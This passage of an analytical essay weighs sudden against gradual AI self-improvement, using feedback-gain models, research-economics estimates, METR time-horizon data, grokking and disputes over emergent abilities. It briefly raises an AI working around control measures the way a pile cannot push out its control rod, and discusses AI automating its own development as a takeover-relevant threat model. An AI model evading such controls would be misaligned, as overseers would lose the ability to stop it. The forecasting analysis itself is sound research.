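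Fermi understood uranium well enough to know in advance when the neutron count would stop levelling off. Yudkowsky warns that someone who only extended the curve, or added bricks to see what would happen, could have caused a disaster, and that nobody understands minds as well as Fermi understood neutrons. He does not offer the comparison as an argument that AI will behave like uranium. He adds that a pile does not try to push the control rod back out, whereas an AI might work around an obstacle.

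The pile is at least as useful to Shah's side. Its k rose smoothly as the rod came out, and nothing new happened inside any atom when k passed 1. A critical point in growth therefore doesn't require a new mechanism. But the pile also shows that a smooth approach doesn't guarantee safety, since only a small increase in k separated a reaction that doubled in minutes from one that would have doubled in a fraction of a second.

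Yudkowsky sketches three possible values of k for AI. If k is below 1, self-improvement dies out. Many search problems need exponentially more computing for each further step, so 10,000 times as much work might bring only four times the gain. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up an economy that was already growing exponentially, a view he tentatively attributes to Hanson. If k is far above 1 and each round of improvement is short, an explosion follows. In support of this third case, he notes that farming, science and computers never let people enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains directly to improve its own mind. He also argues that human evolution didn't need exponentially more selection for each big gain in intelligence. That evidence is about brains improving under selection, and AI researchers may get different returns on their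 effort.

### Learning alone

Ruthenis expects a universal system to become self-sustaining because it no longer needs outside signals. But a system can have this kind of autonomous learning without self-sustaining growth, and vice versa.

The woman who works out tic-tac-toe from the rules learns autonomously. Her insights lead to further insights for an hour or so, until she has nothing left to find. A more gifted mind in a richer field could also stall. If each discovery led on average to half of another, it would learn twice as much as its first discovery gave it and then stop, even though it never needed an experiment.

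An AI laboratory with no human staff could test every idea by experiment. It would depend entirely on outside signals, but its growth would sustain itself if each improvement helped it find more than one further improvement. Premise 3 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an explosion.

If premise 3 is true, a round could be shorter. A laboratory has to spend weeks or months training a new model before it can benefit from most of its discoveries, while a mind that improves by thinking might complete a round in minutes. This is probably the best way to understand Ruthenis's claim that the new loop would outrun the old ones because thought is faster than experiment. In the pile, the new loop corresponds to the neutrons that are released at once.

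### One more loop

According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the strengths of separate loops add up. Within a loop, the strengths of the links multiply, so one weak link weakens the whole loop.

Shah's objection can then be put in numbers. Suppose the new loop that comes with universality has a gain of 0.05:

| Gain of the existing loops | Total effect before | Gain with the new loop | Total effect after |
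|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.85 | 6.7 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 1.02 | no limit |

In the upper row, the new loop helps modestly. In the lower row, the same loop makes growth self-sustaining, but only because the other loops were already so close to the threshold. Any other gain of 0.03, such as from a better programming assistant, would have had the same effect. For universality to matter in its own right, its loop must be strong enough to push growth past the threshold from well below it. If the existing loops total 0.80, that loop needs a gain of at least 0.20.

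Even in the lower row, growth is slow. With a gain of 1.02, improvement doubles every 35 rounds, which is almost nine years if each round takes three months. Making the new loop extremely fast would still leave the doubling time above eight years, because the loop would finish its own small contribution in minutes and further growth would depend on the slow loops. Fermi's pile behaved in this way, because the reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons allowed. An overnight explosion requires the thinking loop to have a gain above 1 by itself. Ruthenis expects this because of premise 4, that existing data already determine much better theories.

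### The research model

Economists have a more detailed model of the loop in AI research. Charles Jones published its basic form in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. When researchers apply it to AI, A stands for the efficiency of the algorithms, so A doubles when the same result takes half as much computing. L is the amount of research labour. The speed at which A improves is

θ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

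where θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, reflects duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers working at once make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

When people do the research, L depends on hiring. If AI systems do it, doubling their efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many, so L rises in proportion to A. Substituting this and dividing by A gives the growth rate of the algorithms as θA^(λ−β), where θ now includes the fixed amount of computing. Growth therefore speeds up as A rises if the ratio λ/β is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

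Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes four months. If β is 0.5, the ratio λ/β is 1.2, each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before, and the tenth takes about two months. If β is 0.75, the ratio is 0.8, each doubling takes 11% more time than the one before, and the tenth takes about ten months.

The ratio is closely related to the gain. Suppose that AI does all the research, the ratio is 0.8, and computing power doubles once a year. The amount of AI labour then eventually doubles five times a year, with one doubling from new computers and four from better algorithms. This matches the formula 1/(1 − k) in the earlier table, with k = 0.8. If no new computers are added, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If the ratio is above 1, growth accelerates even with a fixed stock of computers. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration"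 and stress that automating all AI research is not enough to cause it.

In the example with a ratio of 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into five years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that this result is unrealistic because real feedback comes in steps, and a finite number of steps can produce only a finite result, however much each step adds. Growth could reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per step shrank towards zero, but training and testing a model will always take some time. Growth can still be much faster than exponential, even with steps of fixed length.

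The same paper points out that the model describes a growing number of AI researchers, not increasingly intelligent ones. The model may therefore underestimate what AI could do, since an AI could also improve its intelligence. But there is no agreed scale of intelligence that could replace A, a problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised about growth claims in general.

### Estimates of the ratio

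In fields from farming to semiconductors, new ideas have become harder to find, and steady progress has taken more and more research effort. If AI research follows the same pattern, better algorithms will not keep it accelerating unless they also add to the research workforce.

The common way to estimate the ratio is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues put both at about threefold a year, which makes the ratio 1, exactly the threshold. They then account for AI doing only part of the research. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to this score. For acceleration to sustain itself, each point would have to raise research productivity by 15%. From engineers' reports about their own work, Cunningham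 and colleagues estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. That is roughly 0.6 of the required increase, though they think the figure has been rising.

Their result depends heavily on the speed of algorithmic progress, and estimates of that vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability (compute is the field's word for computing power). Others have put the figure as low as 2.5 or as high as 10. If research inputs triple each year, the ratio and the present gain come out as follows:

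| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Ratio λ/β | Gain if each point adds 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 6-fold | 1.63 | 0.95 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 1.23 |

The bottom row would mean that self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. Its figure is probably too high, because inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Still, published estimates of a single quantity vary enough to move the answer from well below the threshold to well above it.

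In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, worked with ratios from 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the odds that each of three loops could sustain acceleration alone at about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The likelier loops are also slower, because building a factory takes longer than having AI rewrite a program.

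One objection is that the usual method overstates the ratio. Many new algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a method improves efficiency 1.1-fold at one scale and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. Companies have been enlarging their runs while improving their algorithms, so some of what looks like better software is the effect of more compute. An explosion driven by software alone would not have the benefit of that growth in compute.

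Davidson thinks the bias is small, because companies probably compare new algorithms with ones only a few months old. In his illustration, which uses made-up numbers, the correction reduces a year's gain from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. Even a small bias matters when the best estimates of the ratio are this close to 1. If inputs tripled over the same year, the correction would lower the ratio from 1.1 to 0.83, which turns an explosion into a slowdown. Davidson asks companies to publish the real numbers.

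### Whether compute holds research back

Even a better AI researcher needs compute to try out ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Nearly all the rest went into experiments and training models that were never released.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, doubling labour makes progress 46% faster, and multiplying labour by a thousand makes it 45 times as fast. Estimates of λ/β come from years in which staff and compute grew together, so if only labour responds to better software, the ratio has to exceed about 1.8, instead of 1, for a software explosion.

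People who expect an explosion can reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If every doubling of efficiency also doubled the number of experiments a laboratory could run, the threshold for self-sustaining growth would fall back to 1. This argument works for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but it works poorly for the ones Davidson discusses, whose benefits appear only at a large scale.

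Greenblatt's formula also makes the fairly generous assumption that enough labour can always make up for missing compute. If some experiments have a minimum size and cleverness cannot replace them, progress can only go so fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the existing findings on how well labour can replace compute inconclusive. They suggest that a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the staff, twice the compute or twice both.

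Data can also hold research back. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on each year's public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better models had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. An AI that was good at inventing architectures would have missed most of that progress unless it was also good at finding, filtering or writing text.

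Even a loop that accelerates may soon stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits the whole process. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed.

A wider set of feedback loops could remove some of these limits, because a richer economy can buy more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite in their model within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough, but whether it will is the question in dispute.

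### The last tasks to automate

Partial automation offers the strongest gradual route to a steep rise. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI takes over tasks that used to fill 90 of them. Even if the AI needs no time at all, people still need ten days for the rest, so the project goes at most ten times as fast. In general, if AI does a share f of the work, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − f). The limit is lower if the AI takes some time too:

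| Share of work automated | AI needs no time | AI is 1,000 times as fast | AI is 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 91 | 9.2 |
| 100% | no limit | 1,000 | 10 |

If the share left to people halves every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the cap doubles every year. Research speeds up dramatically towards the end, even though automation progresses at a regular rate and no component has to appear suddenly.

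Ruthenis could also use the table to defend the binary view. Perhaps AI can automate every research task that existing concepts cover, which is 99% of the work, but the remaining 1% requires new concepts. A general planner would automate that last 1%. If AI works 1,000 times as fast as people, research would then go from 91 times its old speed to 1,000 times. This may be the best version of the binary view, because it allows AI to do a great deal of research before the threshold and still predicts a sudden jump in growth there.

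This works only if the remaining tasks all depend on the same missing ability. The evidence so far suggests a mixture of weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues report that models tested earlier in 2026 generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but did badly at complex debugging. Other studies found weaknesses in choosing ideas and in carrying them out. Choosing a promising question might need new concepts, but finding a fault in a large program mostly seems to need patience and a good memory. If such weaknesses disappear one at a time, the last gap will close gradually.

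The makeup of the last 1% also matters. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. If the remaining time is spent waiting for a training run to finish, even a universal mind has to wait. It might think of a way to avoid some experiments, but how many depends on how much can be worked out from existing data.

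### The loop already running

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores on the company's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months.

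There are good reasons for caution. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Many of the tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing the details might show others how to go faster, but accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

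The cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that compute causes some of the acceleration. The extra compute could be counted as part of a wider loop, since the company buys it in response to AI's success, but that loop depends on budgets and chip factories and would weaken if either reached a limit.

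These figures allow a rough estimate of the gain. In the simplest model, if AI makes research s times as fast, k is 1 − 1/s. If AI is responsible for 80% of METR's extra speed, research is about 1.7 times as fast and k is about 0.4. Tadepalli's share gives a k of at most 0.3, and the calculation from engineers' reports gave 0.6. All three estimates are well below 1, though they could be too low if recent improvements have not yet fed back into research.

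The gain also seems to be rising. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but the figure could fit with a doubling of overall progress. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, the whole would go twice as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own count, its model Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research since August and taken some part in over 90%. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

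A software loop can go far only if better algorithms can raise capability without ever-larger training runs. Recent disclosures from Anthropic suggest that they can. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that McCandlish said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms and not just from more compute. The company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had generally assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any further training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version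 of the index. Nearly all of that difference came after pretraining, mostly from reinforcement learning.

This weakens the claim that AI can improve only as fast as companies can enlarge their training runs. It doesn't settle the dispute over experiments, because researchers used a lot of compute to find the better methods. McCandlish still calls compute an important foundation of AI research.

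## Sudden and gradual gains in AI systems so far

On both views, single skills can appear suddenly, but the views differ on overall capability. On the continuous view, jumps in separate skills come at different times and average out, so overall capability rises in line with computing power, data and research effort. On the binary view, a new component will at some point improve performance on nearly every kind of problem, and overall capability will then rise faster than those inputs. Ruthenis expects this to resemble grokking, a delayed and often abrupt improvement that researchers first noticed in very small networks. He describes the arrival of general intelligence as the most extreme case of grokking.

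### Grokking and induction heads

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. With 97 hours on the clock, 90 + 10 makes 3. Each network trained on part of a table of answers and had to fill in the rest. In the best-known run, a network learned the half of a division table it was trained on almost perfectly within a thousand steps, but showed hardly any ability to fill in the other half until about step 100,000. By step one million it got nearly all of that half right. The rise looks sudden on the usual chart because the time axis is logarithmic, but it took up most of the run.

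The 2025 textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* compares the change to an "aha moment". Neel Nanda and colleagues found a more gradual process when they analysed the inner workings of such a network in 2023. Their network had learned addition on a 113-hour clock by turning each number into an angle, adding the angles with trigonometric identities and converting the result back. Once they knew the method, they could measure how much it contributed at each stage of training. For about 1,400 passes through the data, the network mostly memorised. Over the next 8,000, the method's contribution grew steadily, while performance on unseen sums barely improved. Performance rose sharply only when the network shed its memorised answers, which had been interfering with the method.

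Ruthenis anticipated part of this in a 2023 post, predicting that training would build the machinery of general intelligence gradually, but that people without very good tools for looking inside the network would see only the moment when the parts suddenly began working together. But Nanda and colleagues could build their measure only because they had already worked out what the network was doing. Nobody can yet do this for a general planner, so even a slow build-up might give no warning.

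Large language models seem to grok too. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that a model goes from memorisation to generalisation at different times for different groups of training data, and often takes longer for the groups it memorises later. This may be why overall progress looks smooth. Suppose a benchmark tests 1,000 skills, and each day for 100 days a different ten go from 0 to 100%. The average rises by one point a day, although no skill improved gradually. For the average to jump, many skills must depend on the same component.

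Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described one such component, the induction head, in 2022. If a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later says "Ms" again, an induction head finds what followed "Ms" the first time and predicts "Okafor". This works even for invented names and unfamiliar patterns, so it helps a model learn from the text it is given. In models with more than one layer, these heads formed during a short period early in training, when the benefit the models got from a longer text also more than doubled. When the researchers changed the design so that the heads could form sooner, this increase also came sooner.

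This is a better precedent for the binary view than grokking in arithmetic, because a single mechanism appeared quickly and helped with text of every kind. But after the window closed, the benefit stayed roughly constant for the rest of training, so the sudden jump didn't lead to faster growth.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Also in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance but sufficiently large ones did much better. They called the large models' abilities on these tasks emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks as examples. If many abilities arrived this way, developers could not use their existing models to predict what the next one would do.

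Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps often came from the scoring. Over 92% of the claimed cases on one large collection of tests used one of two metrics that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. If a model's accuracy on each digit of a five-digit answer rises from 50% to 90%, its accuracy on the whole answer rises from about 3% to about 59%. The same models improve smoothly when they get credit for each correct digit.

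*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of the argument. The pass rate on a test is the probability that a model's underlying score exceeds the pass mark. Suppose the score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the pass mark is 5. As the average score rises from 3 to 7 in steps of 1, the pass rate rises from 2% to 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%.

Later work has found cases that Schaeffer's explanation does not cover. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that it accounts for some emergent abilities, but note that sharp transitions also appear with continuous metrics. For example, a study by Du and colleagues, discussed in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. Abilities appeared once prediction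 error fell below a threshold, and the threshold remained when answers were given partial credit. This rule is less useful for today's models, because many of their gains in coding and mathematics come from reinforcement learning, which follows training on text prediction.

Chance also affects whether gains look sudden. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes networks trained to add short numbers and tested on longer ones. The researchers trained many copies at each network size, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. At many sizes the copies fell into two groups, one that added longer numbers well and one that did not. Depending on which copies the researchers compared across sizes, performance could appear to rise smoothly or jump suddenly.

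Both sides can use this result. Suppose the chance that a run succeeds is 10% for a small network, 50% for a medium one and 90% for a large one. The average over many runs rises steadily, which supports Shah's view, but within any one run the ability is nearly all or nothing. A company that can afford only one large training run will see either a failure or a success, and won't have an average from which to predict the ability.

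### Fifty steps in a row

An AI agent that carries out a project has to get many steps right in a row. If every step must succeed and the errors are independent, the chance of finishing is the reliability per step multiplied by itself once for each step:

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps | Length with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | almost 0 | 7 steps |
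| 95% | 60% | 8% | almost 0 | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% | 693 steps |

Raising an agent's success rate on single steps from 95% to 99% is a small gain, but it raises the success rate on 50-step projects from 8% to 61%. Someone who needs the whole project done cares about the second figure. An agent that finishes one project in twelve is hardly worth using, but one that finishes most of them might change how a company works. So a jump can have sudden consequences even if its cause is smooth.

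The length of task an agent can manage, shown in the last column, roughly doubles each time the error rate halves. If developers halve the error rate at regular intervals, that length grows exponentially without any new mechanism.

Real agents can also notice and correct their mistakes. If an agent with 99% per-step reliability learns to correct nine in ten of its errors, its 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693. If it corrected nearly every error, the length of the task would hardly matter. Checking its own work is therefore one of the skills most likely to cause a large jump in what an agent can do. Ruthenis's premise about learning without outside signals depends on the same skill.

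### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures something like the last column, but in working time instead of steps. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time people needed. The agent's time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50% success. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, and it can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can score.

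GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The model of independent steps can't explain this pattern by itself, since an agent that failed only through accumulated slips would sometimes succeed at nearly every task of that length. Some of the tasks probably required something GPT-5 could not do at all.

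In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the trend again:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth has sped up on both sets of tasks, but the estimates for individual models depend heavily on which set is used. The new set raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

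METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January estimates, also found growth of about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of companies' spending on compute. By November 2026, growth had not slowed, nor had it sped up again by as much as it did the first time.

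The measurements are too rough to rule out a smaller break. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's range for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours, which leaves it unclear whether the recent speed-up is real. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at the current pace, so a sudden leap worth several months could easily go unnoticed.

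### Reasoning models and the capability indices

Indices that combine many benchmarks need a common scale for easy and hard questions. Epoch AI builds its mathematics index by giving each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score, choosing the scores that best fit the results. On a typical question, a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly if its ability equals the difficulty, 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher.

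In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures (Epoch's general capabilities index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index), the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older models.

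That is a break in both level and slope, and it came with a change in how the systems work, so it is the closest recorded match to what the binary view predicts. But several things changed within a few months, including how much compute models used for each answer and how heavily companies relied on reinforcement learning. A smoothly accelerating curve also fits each measure well on its own. The three measures that accelerated draw mostly on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models.

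Another break in the trend may have come in late 2025. METR found that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and others have considered whether a jump could explain this instead. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos, Anthropic's largest line of models, with no other change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted the data and found that they fit quite well with a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times as steep. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it is.

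OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) puts the growth of the company's internal version of the Epoch index at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates growth of 14 points a year since late 2024.

| Measure | Break in level | Break in slope |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, time horizon and mathematics index | one-off jump with reasoning models | 2 to 3 times as steep |
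| WeirdML V2 | none found | none found |
| Anthropic's index | disputed, at Mythos | 1.6 to 1.9 times as steep |
| OpenAI's index | no estimate | about 1.2 times Epoch AI's rate |

The slopes depend partly on the scale. Benchmarks can usually rank two models correctly, but they don't measure how far apart the models are. Stretching or squeezing the upper part of an index makes recent progress look faster or slower. A smooth adjustment can turn an accelerating curve into a straight line, but it can't remove a true jump or a sharp corner. So if the break is abrupt, the binary view's prediction doesn't depend on the scale. But with only a few leading models a year, a sharp corner is hard to tell from a gentle bend.

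### Work that computers cannot check

A general planner should help with every kind of problem, so the breadth of a break matters as much as its size. METR's November tests included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index.

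OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents complete real research tasks inside the company without help. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

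These rates put the 50% point at roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in messy real work, and that the gap is widening. He may be right about the gap, but a success rate that doubles in seven months is still fast progress, and employees may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved. The unevenness of the gains is more relevant to the dispute between Ruthenis and Shah. Reasoning models improved a lot where training could reward correct answers, and much less elsewhere. Better training explains this pattern more easily than the arrival of a general ability does.

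Ruthenis can agree, having argued in the 2023 post that language models have a vast stock of ready-made knowledge but "zero fluid intelligence", meaning they cannot work out new methods for unfamiliar problems. Attempts to measure this ability have given mixed results. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a graded AGI score, with up to ten points for each of ten areas of human cognition. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. In reasoning about new problems, the area closest to fluid intelligence, GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 and GPT-5 scored 7. Both scored 0 in storing long-term memories.

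Scores changed more dramatically on François Chollet's ARC puzzles, which require a solver to infer a new rule from a few examples. The best language models scored 0% in 2020 and 5% in 2024, and then OpenAI's o3 scored 76% in December 2024. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, and o3 used far more compute per puzzle than earlier models.

If these tests measure fluid intelligence, language models acquired a good deal of it within two years, and progress then became two to three times as fast in some fields. That is far from an explosion. If the tests don't measure it, Ruthenis needs to suggest a better one. The graded score alone can't show whether general intelligence is all or nothing, because adding up ten areas assumes that it comes in parts.

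### Jumps in other technologies

Records of older technologies give a rough idea of how often to expect a jump. Hanson calls innovation "lumpy" when a few large discoveries account for much of the progress. He thinks most innovation, including in AI, consists of many small improvements. As evidence, he points out that citations are spread about as unevenly across papers in AI as in other fields, whereas a field that advanced through rare breakthroughs should have a few papers cited far more than the rest.

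AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for past technologies that had jumped ahead of their earlier trend. By 2020 it had found ten events that each clearly delivered more than a century of progress at the previous rate. In 1858 the first transatlantic telegraph cut the time needed to send a short message across the ocean from more than a week to less than a day. The first nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. Such jumps are probably rarer than these findings suggest, because AI Impacts looked at cases that people had proposed as likely examples.

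Most of the jumps were also narrow. The telegraph transformed how people sent messages but not how they moved cargo, and AlphaFold 2's leap in 2020 was in predicting the shapes of proteins. This record suggests that a sudden gain in one AI skill is quite likely and a sudden gain in all of them is unlikely. But a narrow jump can still change the world, and nuclear weapons, a jump in explosive power, are the most worrying example.

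### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Christiano made the continuous view testable in 2018 by predicting that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At today's growth of about 3% a year, doubling takes more than twenty years, so even his gradual scenario is extremely fast. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI with an enormous effect, someone will build one that is slightly worse. If the slightly worse one is nearly as valuable, companies will already be making a lot of money from it and investing heavily in improving it, which leaves little room for a sudden leap.

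In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that some thresholds matter only once a technology crosses them. An atomic pile with a gain slightly below 1 produces no runaway reaction at all. Likewise, an AI that can almost improve itself might earn very little, and investors might not recognise what they had.

The 50-step projects support both Yudkowsky and Christiano. An agent that is 95% reliable at each step is nearly as good as one that is 99% reliable but worth far less, as Yudkowsky would expect. But anyone who tracked the error rate could have predicted when agents would become useful, and companies paid for unreliable agents long before those agents could finish large projects. Both facts fit Christiano's account better.

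The two also disagreed about when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave about an 8% chance of this happening by 2025, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it, scoring 35 points out of 42. This counts modestly in Yudkowsky's favour, since he had considered it about twice as likely. But Google DeepMind's systems had come within one point of a gold medal the year before, so progress was faster than Christiano expected but not sudden.

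### Testing the binary view from outside

A large, general jump in scores without a matching jump in inputs would be strong evidence against Shah's continuous view. Years of smooth progress would be weaker evidence against Ruthenis's binary view, because Ruthenis can say that no system has crossed the threshold yet, or that one has but is still too weak for anyone to notice.

cfoster0 asked what Ruthenis would expect to see if there were no sharp threshold. Ruthenis answered that animals would differ much more in their mental abilities, people would generalise less well, and some processes in the world would be fundamentally beyond human understanding. cfoster0 replied that the world was incomprehensible to people at first, and that they came to understand it through work that accumulated over a long time. Both already knew these facts when they formed their views, so the facts can't be used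 to test what AI will do next.

*From Approximation to Emergence* argues that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds when the metric, prompt and test questions change, and if researchers can find the mechanism and intervene on it. For example, if removing one component of a network left it able to solve familiar problems but unable to solve unfamiliar ones in any field, that would be good evidence for a general planner. However, a network might also spread the ability over many parts.

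Other observations would favour the binary view:

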